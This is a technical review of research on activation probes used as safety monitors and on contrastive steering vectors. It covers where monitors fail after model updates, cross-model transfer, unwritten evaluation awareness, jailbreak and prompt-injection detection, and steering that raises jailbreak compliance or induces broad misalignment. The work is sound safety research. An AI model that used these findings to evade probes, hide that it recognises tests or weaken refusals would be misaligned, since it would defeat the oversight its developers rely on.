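The selected probe is no longer linear, since it passes each activation through a small neural network before scoring it. The linear probe in the second row of the table raised too many false alarms to be useful, but it caught 98% of long attacks, which suggests that the way of combining tokens matters more than the network, at least for finding those attacks.

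Kramár and colleagues also tested shifts other than length. Their selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. People who try to evade a probe can lower its detection rate further.

### A new version of the same model

Updating a model changes its activations, so an old probe might stop working. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek had made the distilled model by fine-tuning the base model on reasoning written by its stronger R1 model. The training prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark that contrasts safe questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with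 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words.

Tsatsos also computed the mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts for each model. This direction had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the probes' AUROC, which was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a second benchmark that he never used for training, AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

A rotation of 30° sounds large, but a probe can lose little from it. Suppose the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

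$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the activations form two equal round clouds, rotating the direction between them by an angle $\theta$ leaves the old probe with a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation. For 30° that is 87%, which lowers an AUROC of 0.93 to about 0.90. In the distilled models the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the angles predict. Part of the rotation may have gone into directions that the probes ignore, though Tsatsos treats this as an exploratory finding.

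The probes' performance fell far more on new prompts than on new models. On OR-Bench, their AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, even on the base models. The best text-only classifier scored 0.64 there, so the weakest of the four probes beat it by only 0.03.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about model updates. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. The probes were then tested after twelve kinds of update, at six layers and with five random samples of the training data, which gave 2,520 completed cases. Some updates quantised the model, storing its numbers with fewer bits, and others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights.

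Quantising the model lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases, but fine-tuning did so in 43–54%. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven fell below an AUROC of 0.70. Across all updates, probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that detect requests a model should refuse.

Duan trained the refusal probes on XSTest, the same benchmark that Tsatsos used. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Tsatsos tested the kind of probe that held up best in Duan's experiments. Tsatsos's result doesn't show that a probe for personal information would still work after the same updates.

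The updated models usually still contained the information, since new probes trained on their activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a repair that requires no labels. He ran the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts, fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it by a lenient criterion, which required only recovering half of the loss or bringing AUROC above 0.70. For personal information, the repaired probes did about as well as they had on the original model.

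### A different model

Unrelated models may have different numbers of layers and activation coordinates, and even when the numbers match, the coordinates have no common meaning. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved standard probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have activations of the same size, and the probes did no better than chance.

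They then described each text by its similarity to a fixed set of other texts, the anchors. They joined the activations from all layers of a model into one long vector $g(x)$ for each text $x$ and measured its angle to the corresponding vector of each anchor $a_i$:

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\!\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(a_i)\|}\right).$$

With 300 anchors, every model represents a text with 300 angles, and the $i$-th angle always refers to the same anchor. A probe trained on one model's angles can then score another model's angles. The new model only has to process the anchors once, which requires no labels.

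Bakker and Louizos moved probes from one model to another and measured how much of the advantage over chance they kept, compared with probes trained on the target model's own angles. In predicting whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem would be correct, a moved probe had an AUROC of 0.780 and a native one 0.818, so the moved probe kept (0.780 − 0.5)/(0.818 − 0.5), or 88%, of the advantage. The average share kept was 91% for predicting the correct answers to quiz questions and 85% for detecting unsafe exchanges. Despite these averages, some moved probes failed completely. On true-or-false style questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, probes moved to Llama-3.2-3B scored close to chance, although a probe trained on that model did well.

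Results were more uneven when the dataset changed along with the model. A safety probe trained on BeaverTails, a set of curated prompts, scored 0.65 on Toxic-chat, a set of real conversations. Transfer in the opposite direction scored 0.80. A mathematics probe scored 0.71 when moved to another model and easier word problems, while a standard probe scored only 0.63 even though just the problems changed.

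### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, which misses any recognition the model does not write down. A probe could in principle detect this unwritten recognition, but checking the probe requires knowing when it has occurred.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) provides such a check. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a particular property so that they can study it. This one is a version of Qwen3.5-27B that adds a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognises an evaluation, but mostly doesn't mention the evaluation in its reasoning. Researchers can use the sign to tell which answers the model gave when it recognised an evaluation.

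The sign does respond to the idea of an evaluation. When the system prompt said that the interaction was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in less than 1% of answers on every dataset in that test. Without that statement, it appeared in almost every answer to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The sign therefore mainly shows that the model recognises exam-like questions, and is a poor guide to whether it recognises safety tests.

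The researchers fitted ten linear probes to the original Qwen model and used them to predict the sign in the organism. The best probe had a median AUROC of only 0.661 across four benchmarks. It scored 0.85 and 0.79 on two of them and close to chance on the others (0.51 and 0.53). The 0.85 is doubtful because the prompts in that benchmark begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.97. The 0.661 is also probably somewhat optimistic, because it is the best median from ten probes and eleven token positions.

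More elaborate methods did not do much better. One that translates activations into words reached a median of 0.717, and one that has a second model answer questions about an activation reached 0.632.

The organism's activations may still contain the information. The probes were trained on a different version of the model and on different texts, and either difference could explain the low scores. But anyone using a probe on a real model faces the same difficulty, because a real model has no section sign to train the probe on.

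### Thresholds and rare cases

The right cut-off, or threshold, for an alarm depends on how rare the true cases are. Suppose a probe catches 80% of true cases, has a false-positive rate of 1%, and monitors traffic in which 1 input in 10,000 is a true case. A million inputs then contain 100 true cases and 999,900 harmless ones. The probe catches 80 true cases and raises 9,999 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are real is

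$$\frac{80}{80+9{,}999} \approx 0.8\%.$$

Catching all 100 cases would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1.0%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%. The large share of false alarms is one reason to send flagged inputs to a second, more expensive check.

AUROC is a poor measure of performance at low false-positive rates. A probe that scores 95% of true cases above every harmless example and the other 5% below all of them has an AUROC of 0.95, and it can catch 95% of true cases with no false alarms. Another probe could have the same AUROC by scoring every true case above 95% of the harmless examples and below the other 5%, but it would catch nothing until the false-positive rate reached 5%.

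Real probes can come close to the second example. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) trained logistic probes on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts to detect jailbreaks, then tested them on twelve published jailbreak families. On one family, the probe for Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.97 but caught none of the jailbreaks at a threshold set for 1% false positives. The table gives averages over all twelve families. The two middle columns use thresholds set on real users' prompts. The last column uses a threshold set for 5% false positives on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied to real users' prompts from the ToxicChat dataset.

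| Model | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives | Actual false positives with the Dolly threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.95 | 36% | 71% | 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.94 | 42% | 68% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 29% | 51% | 17% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.89 | 19% | 40% | 16% |

The probes give curated prompts lower scores than the varied messages of real users, so a threshold that suits curated prompts is too low for real users' messages. Dolly was also part of the probes' training data. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false positives back to about 5% or less, but the probes then caught fewer jailbreaks. For Llama-2, the share caught fell from 95% to 71%.

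Tsatsos found a similar problem with his probes for harmful requests. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. At the default threshold, where the estimated probability of harm is one half, the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, and the distilled-model probes flagged 38% to 68%. OR-Bench includes these prompts because they sound harmful, so the rate on ordinary traffic would be lower. On 500 everyday instructions it was 0% to 3%.

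Sadhu and colleagues found that their compliance direction transferred to new regulatory domains but its threshold did not. When they used one fixed threshold across domains, meant to catch 95% of violations, the false-positive rate rose to between 77% and 94%.

Repeated checks make false alarms worse. Xueping Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, considers agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. If each check has a false-positive rate $p$ and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

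$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ = 5%, the chance of at least one flag in ten independent checks is 40%. Checks on one task are seldom independent, so the actual figure may be lower, but an operator who looks only at the rate per check will underestimate the workload.

Gao also calculates how many harmless examples one needs to set a threshold with confidence. To be 95% sure that the false-positive rate is at most $\alpha$, even the strictest usable threshold requires at least

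$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

independent harmless examples. For a rate of 5% that means 59 examples, and for 1% it means 299. The rate of 0.008% from the example above would require about 37,000, and they would have to resemble the traffic that the probe will actually see.

In one of Gao's experiments, a Qwen2.5-7B agent read documents with hidden malicious instructions, and a probe predicted whether the agent would follow them. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but it was of little use as an alarm because, at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt went wrong. Gao had required at least 40 such cases before drawing conclusions, so Gao labels the result insufficiently supported.

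AUROC can also hide the effect of a model update. After updates, the AUROC of Duan's probes for high-stakes situations fell by a median of only 0.014, but the share of true cases they caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

### Hardware and number format

The same model can produce slightly different activations on the same text. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s first and then adding 100 gives 101. On graphics processors, the order depends partly on the batch size, which is the number of texts processed together.

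Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested how batch size and number format affect probes' classifications. He trained 768 probes, some linear and some small neural networks, to detect sentiment and spam in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. He then ran the models on the same texts with three batch sizes and three number formats and compared each probe's classifications.

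For activations at the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts changed, and accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points. When only the batch size varied, with 32-bit numbers, none of the 201,960 verdicts changed. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which keeps fewer digits than float16, produced about eight times as much noise in the activations, but this also had little effect on the probes.

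A probe's verdicts are less stable on text that the model generates, because rounding can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the texts then diverge. In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the twentieth word in a quarter of the texts. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the generated words differed, compared with 0.12–0.15% where they matched, so most of the instability comes from differences in the generated text. The changes went equally in both directions, so AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points and would not have revealed them.

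Khatri excluded one configuration from his results because some of Gemma-3-4B's activations exceed the largest number that float16 can store, which made most of the recorded activations unusable.

### What predicts transfer

Duan tested whether he could predict which probes an update would damage before testing them on the updated model. He trained a predictor on features such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original AUROC and the distance between the class averages, then used it to rank probes by expected damage. For a type of update the predictor had never seen, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a model it had never seen, the advantage almost disappeared (0.67 against 0.64), but the study included only two models, so this is weak evidence either way.

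The angle between the old and new concept directions is a poor guide to how AUROC changes. Tsatsos found no clear relation across eight comparisons, and the four largest rotations came with AUROC changes between −0.011 and +0.010. He also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Under distillation, most of them rotated about as much as the safety direction, so a rotation of this size seems to be a general effect of the update.

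When the data changes, the distance between old and new texts is more informative. Bakker and Louizos found that the real conversations in Toxic-chat lay farther from the BeaverTails anchors than BeaverTails's own texts did, which is consistent with the weak transfer from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat. Across 36 combinations of model and quiz dataset, probes also transferred better to target models that answered more questions correctly.

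Other failures have no good explanation yet. When Bakker and Louizos transferred probes that predict correct mathematical solutions to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the probes scored 0.52. A probe trained on that model reached 0.79, and quiz probes transferred to it successfully. GPT-OSS was the only model in the mathematics test that sends each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks, which may or may not be the cause. Duan's probes for personal information were especially fragile, perhaps partly because two of his seven fine-tuning conditions retrained how the model handles such information. In the deception experiments, neither a component's variance nor its weight in the original probe predicted whether it would transfer.

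## Contrastive steering vectors: how they are built and how unevenly they work

Building a steering vector takes little more than a set of contrasting texts and a subtraction. The vector's average effect on behaviour is usually in the intended direction, but it has the opposite effect on a large minority of inputs and often changes other behaviours too.

### The recipe

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it continued a new prompt. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", while the steered model wrote "you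 are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

A steering vector built from a single pair of prompts captures every difference between them, including differences unrelated to the concept. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues therefore averaged over many pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). Most later studies of reliability use their version, which is described below with an example from Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

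1. Write questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. To steer towards short-sightedness, one question offers (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars now.
2. Run the model on the question followed by "(B", the short-sighted answer, and again on the question followed by "(A".
3. Record the activation at the answer letter in both runs, at one chosen layer.
4. Subtract the second activation from the first and average the differences over all the questions.
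5. Add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers new prompts.

In symbols, the steering vector and the intervention are

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(x_i, y_i^+) - h(x_i, y_i^-)\right], \qquad h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $x_i$ is a question, $y_i^+$ the answer with the behaviour, $y_i^-$ the answer without it, $h$ the activation and $\alpha$ the steering strength. This $v$ is the mean difference from the earlier sections before anyone scales it to length one. Researchers randomise which letter goes with which answer, so that the difference between "A" and "B" averages out.

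Rimsky and colleagues used a contrastive steering vector to make Llama 2 7B more or less sycophantic. At a strength of 2, the model praised a user's plan to eat only dessert, and at −2, it declined to recommend the diet.

The thesis also found that, for most of the 36 behaviours tested, a vector averaged over 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one averaged over 500. Vectors averaged over only 5 to 30 pairs varied widely from sample to sample.

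### Layer, position and strength

Researchers usually choose the layer by trying all of them on validation data, and the middle layers usually work best. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that the best layer hardly varied between behaviours, so they used layer 13 of Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 of Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat throughout. But when Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, towards talking about weddings, the effect peaked at layer 6, where over 90% of the continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

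Researchers agree less about which token positions to change. Rimsky and colleagues added the vector at every position after the instruction, while Tan and colleagues added it only at the last token of a multiple-choice question. Others also change the prompt's tokens. The total disturbance depends on how many positions receive the vector, so a strength that works in one set-up may be too weak or too strong in another.

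The effect of a given strength also depends on how one scales $v$. If $v$ is the unscaled mean difference, a strength of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour exactly onto the average with it. But the length of the mean difference varies between behaviours, so the same strength shifts activations further for some behaviours than for others. The alternative is to set the size of the shift as a fraction of the activation's typical length. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a model between descriptions of calm and stormy seas, tried eight such fractions from 0.05 to 0.5 at each of 28 layers. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strength, and was easier from calm to storm than from storm to calm. The most effective settings were not the most usable, because the text became less coherent, as rated by Claude Sonnet 4.6, as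 the strength rose.

### Why strong steering damages the text

Part of the reason is geometric. A transformer block normalises the activation before using it, which fixes its overall size. A long steering vector therefore shrinks everything else. If the vector is at right angles to an activation and has $r$ times its length, normalisation scales the original content by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}.$$

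This leaves 89% of the original signal for $r$ = 0.5, 71% for $r$ = 1 and only 32% for $r$ = 3. The signal that shrinks includes the grammar, the topic and whatever else the model needs to continue the sentence.

Adding a steering vector may also produce an activation unlike any that the model encountered in training. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) gives this explanation for the repetitive and unnatural text that appears at high steering strength. When Gemma-2 2B was steered towards fear, sadness or less toxic language, the effect grew with strength at first and then levelled off, while repetition and perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is) worsened sharply.

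The damage depends on the direction of steering. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply when steering induced an extreme persona than when it pushed towards neutral behaviour. Standard tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict the collapse. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) links the loss of coherence in Qwen3.6-27B to how far the activations move. At high strengths, uniform steering raised cross-entropy, another measure of improbable text, but two methods that made smaller, more controlled shifts did not cause the same rise.

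Even moderate steering can make a model perform worse. Turner and colleagues reduced the toxicity score of OPT, an open model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112, but their measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8. On the newer LLaMA-3, toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108 and disfluency rose only from 6.3 to 6.7. According to *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a critical review of the field, steering tends to lower general performance, often considerably, and many papers either don't measure this drop or measure it in ways that understate it.

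### Which activations to build the vector from

Researchers often build a steering vector by averaging activations over text that already shows the behaviour. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. They steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters towards 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, using many emojis or refusing requests. They varied the source text and whether they used the activations at its last token or the average over all its tokens. An answer counted as a success if a language model judged that it both showed the target and was still readable. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

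| Text used to build the vector | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 48 | 33 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 25 | 43 |
| Answer only | 22 | 20 |

The best source is the activation at the last token of a prompt that gives an instruction, such as "Answer every question in an emoji-heavy style", followed by a question. The prompt contains no example of the behaviour. Ye and colleagues suggest that this activation contains what the model is about to do, and that this is more useful for steering than a record of what it has already written. Averages of activations over a prompt and its answer may work fairly well because a model halfway through an emoji-heavy answer is also about to write more emojis.

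To separate the two explanations, they used 16 tasks, such as giving the antonym of a word, which are complete once the answer appears. Vectors taken from just before the answer steered far better than vectors taken from text that included it. They also took the vectors built from prompts with answers and removed the component along a direction found just before the answer, which lowered success rates by 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model.

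The activation at the last token before an answer also carries information about the question and the chat format. Ye and colleagues removed this information by running the model on the same final question without the instruction or examples, and subtracting the resulting activation. With simple averaging, this raised success from 60% for an ordinary contrast to 86% on Gemma-2-9B-IT, and from 35% to 55% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These figures are the best over many layers and strengths, so success should be lower when the settings are fixed in advance. The main ranking still held when the researchers chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another.

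Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that the choice of source hardly mattered. They compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, with activations recorded before the answer in some and at the answer letter in others, and none was clearly better. But they used one layer and one steering strength, and they scored the model's choice between two answers to multiple-choice questions. Ye and colleagues scored free text at the best setting for each source. The source may matter more when the model has to write a whole answer.

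### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets covering personality traits, political views and risky behaviours such as sycophancy. They built each vector on 40% of the examples, tested it on 50%, and used the remaining 10% to choose settings. For each test question, they computed the logit difference between the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that doesn't, with the vector added at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a straight line to these seven values and called its slope the steerability. A slope of 2 means raising the strength by 1 raises the logit difference by 2.

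Fitting the line separately for each question revealed failures that the average hides. Suppose steering raises the logit difference by 2 on two thirds of the questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest. The average effect is +1, even though the vector works backwards on a third of the questions. Tan and colleagues call such inputs anti-steerable and found that they made up almost half the inputs in several of their datasets.

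Braun and colleagues confirmed the pattern on 36 of these behaviours with Llama-2-7B-chat, building each vector from 250 examples and testing it on 500. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50%, no better than chance, for the least reliable.

Some of the variation comes from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues found that a vector could be much more effective when the desired answer was "B" rather than "A", or "Yes" rather than "No". Which letter worked better depended on the behaviour. This bias remained although they had balanced the letters in the training examples. Correcting for the model's initial tendency to choose one letter does not remove it either, because the bias is in how far steering moves the answer. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained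 after accounting for the A/B and Yes/No effects.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Lang Gao, 2026) proposes a geometric explanation for why no single direction works for every input. On this hypothesis, a concept has a central axis, and an input's response to the vector also depends on where its activation lies in the plane perpendicular to that axis. Inputs in a "sensitive sector" of the plane respond, and others do not. Anyone using this to improve steering would first have to find the sector.

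How well a vector works also depends on the prompt. Tan and colleagues built vectors with a neutral prompt and applied them when the user's message or the system prompt encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt generally remained so, but the effect was weaker on average, especially for Qwen. Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem in practice because people often want to steer a model towards behaviour it would not otherwise show.

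### Predicting which behaviours will steer

Braun and colleagues looked for properties of the training activations that distinguish behaviours that can be steered reliably from the others. The first is how similar the activation differences are in direction. Each training question gives one difference, and the steering vector is the average of these differences, which represents them well only if they point in similar directions. They measured the cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector. Behaviours with higher average similarity had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

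The less the differences agree in direction, the shorter their average is and the less it aligns with each of them. Suppose all differences have the same length and any two have cosine similarity $c$. With many examples, the average is about $\sqrt{c}$ times as long as a single difference, and its cosine similarity with each difference is also about $\sqrt{c}$. Both values are about 0.9 when $c$ = 0.81 and about 0.3 when $c$ = 0.09.

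So at a fixed strength of 1, a behaviour with scattered differences is also steered with a shorter vector, which could explain part of the link between agreement and effect size. Vector length is a less convincing explanation for the anti-steerable inputs, because a longer vector in the same direction would generally move them further the wrong way.

The second property is how well the vector separates the training examples. Braun and colleagues projected the activations onto the line through the two class averages and computed

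$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average projections of examples with and without the behaviour, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. For bell curves of equal width, a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 and a $d'$ of 3 to 0.98. For the behaviours that steered best, the two groups formed tight, separate clusters, while for those that steered worst they overlapped. The thesis found that other measures of separation, including AUROC, gave similar rankings to $d'$, and that vectors for the more steerable behaviours also stabilised with fewer examples.

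Both properties are useful because researchers can compute them from the training activations before steering. The evidence is a correlation across 36 behaviours in one model, all tested in multiple-choice format, so it supports using the properties to screen out unpromising behaviours more than to guarantee that a promising one will work. Braun and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that steering fails when the model has no coherent direction for the behaviour, but poorly designed training questions could produce the same scatter.

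### Other models and related methods

Steerability seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama and Qwen were steerable on mostly the same datasets, although the two models differ in size, architecture and training data. Two models are too few to confirm that this holds generally.

Evidence from many more models exists only for related methods. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three of them on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of the three is contrastive steering as described above:

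- DoLa adds no vector. It compares the next-word probabilities at the last layer with those that the logit lens gives at an earlier layer, and favours words whose probability has grown.
- A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating words. Researchers add it to the activation.
- A task vector is the activation from such a prompt at one layer. Researchers put it in place of the original activation.

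The original study of DoLa reported gains in truthfulness for the first Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues reproduced a gain on Llama 7B, whose accuracy on the stricter form of TruthfulQA rose from 26% to 32%. Part of the gain originally reported on another TruthfulQA measure came from treating unnormalised scores as log-probabilities. Even with the best settings they found for each model, accuracy rose in only two of the ten models tested, stayed the same in five and fell in three. The largest drop was on Qwen 2 72B, from 44% to 39%.

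DoLa relies on correct answers gaining probability gradually over the layers. In the models Da Silva and colleagues examined, correct and incorrect answers began to gain probability at the same layer, so an earlier layer offered little useful contrast. Function vectors and task vectors also worked much better in some models than in others, and in some model families they brought no improvement even after extensive tuning.

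These results make success on one or two models weak evidence for any method that relies on a particular internal mechanism. They do not show that contrastive vectors also fail in the models tested.

### Side effects on other behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes many others. The researchers listed 67 behaviours, from conciseness to refusal, and built a mean-difference vector for each in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. For each of these, the researchers found the range of strengths that left the text intact and generated answers at five strengths within it. Another language model then scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

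Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or 22 to 33 unintended changes for every steered behaviour. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest on Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects do not come merely from disturbing the model.

A single pattern explained about 64% of the variation in these effects, with many vectors making the answers either more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative, or more terse. A researcher who steers for thoroughness and sees other qualities improve may therefore be seeing longer explanations. But about half of the significant effects changed little after Ong and colleagues removed this pattern.

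Side effects are often asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. Cosine similarity cannot predict this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever vector comes first. The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

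Ong and colleagues could predict them somewhat better with linear probes. They trained a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour $j$ on activations a few layers after the point of steering, using only unsteered text. They also fitted a linear map $W$ that predicts those later activations from the earlier ones. The forecast for the effect of vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is then

$$r_j^\top W v_i.$$

For the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at predicting which effects would be large, and knowing which behaviours tend to change under any steering worked better for that. All of these scores depend on a language model judge. A second model agreed closely with it, but human raters reproduced its ordering for only four of the fifteen behaviours they checked.

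Some of the unintended changes affect safety. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that steering towards traits with no obvious connection to refusal, such as openness, changed how often chat models complied with harmful requests. The effect was larger when the request also contained a simple jailbreak. They attribute the effect to overlap between the steering vector and a refusal direction, the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests. Removing the overlapping component from the vectors weakened the effect.

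Ong and colleagues, by contrast, found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and the change in refusal. The two studies used different prompts, and one measured successful jailbreaks while the other measured judged refusal, so both findings may hold in their own settings. A vector that barely overlaps with the refusal direction still needs a direct safety test.

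Such a test should include jailbreaks. *STR* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce side effects, cites experiments in which steering left general ability and ordinary refusals intact but made the model easier to jailbreak.

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) produced broader harm with a vector built from two models instead of two sets of texts. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same programming requests, and averaged the differences between their activations. Adding this average to the original model's activations made it give harmful answers in areas unrelated to code, such as financial advice and disinformation. The rate of coherent harmful answers rose with steering strength, then fell as the text degenerated. The experiment shows that a steering vector can cause such broad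 harm, but not how often ordinary contrastive vectors do.

### From steering to a claim about representation

A steering experiment can show that pushing along $v$ produces a behaviour, but this does not establish that the model uses $v$ to represent the corresponding concept when nobody is steering it.

Braun and colleagues' results from comparing seven prompt types already conflict with this conclusion. Vectors for the same behaviour, built from different prompt types, had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they steered about equally well. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.07 are nearly at right angles, so they cannot both be the single direction for the behaviour, although each might contain a small part of it.

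Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, used sparse autoencoders to test whether steering vectors encode concepts. If a vector encodes a concept, its decomposition into autoencoder features should include the feature for that concept. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The test assumes that the autoencoder has a correctly labeled feature for each concept, so missing or mislabeled features could also explain the low match rate.

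The most direct counterexamples come from John Hewitt's *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which examines two claims that Chris Olah of Anthropic had set out as part of the hypothesis. The first is that the length of a feature's vector represents its intensity, so pushing further along a direction should give more of the same concept. The second is that adding two features' vectors represents the presence of both.

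To test the first claim, Hewitt trained a single direction $v$ and four strengths, so that

$$h + \alpha_1 v, \quad h + \alpha_2 v, \quad h + \alpha_3 v, \quad h + \alpha_4 v$$

each steer the model for a different task, and only for that task. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. Someone who tested only the strength for this task would find a vector that selectively produces negative text, and might call it the negative-sentiment direction. At another strength the same direction produces something else.

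For the second claim, he trained two vectors that each steer for one task but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task. If each vector represented its own task, their sum should have steered for both.

Neither result is mysterious, because the layers after the intervention are not linear. Suppose a later part of the network computes

$$f(\alpha) = \max(0,\alpha-1) - 2\max(0,\alpha-2) + \max(0,\alpha-3).$$

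This function is zero up to a strength of 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2 and is zero again from 3 onwards. A behaviour that depends on $f$ appears only at strengths between 1 and 3, and other behaviours can depend on similar functions that cover other ranges. A real model need not contain this exact function, but the example shows how one direction can have several separate effects.

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural. He found them by gradient descent, adjusting the vector step by step until the desired responses became likely, with a KL-divergence penalty. Such a search can exploit any quirk of the network. A mean difference is computed from the model's own activations on ordinary text, so it is more likely to reflect something the model uses.

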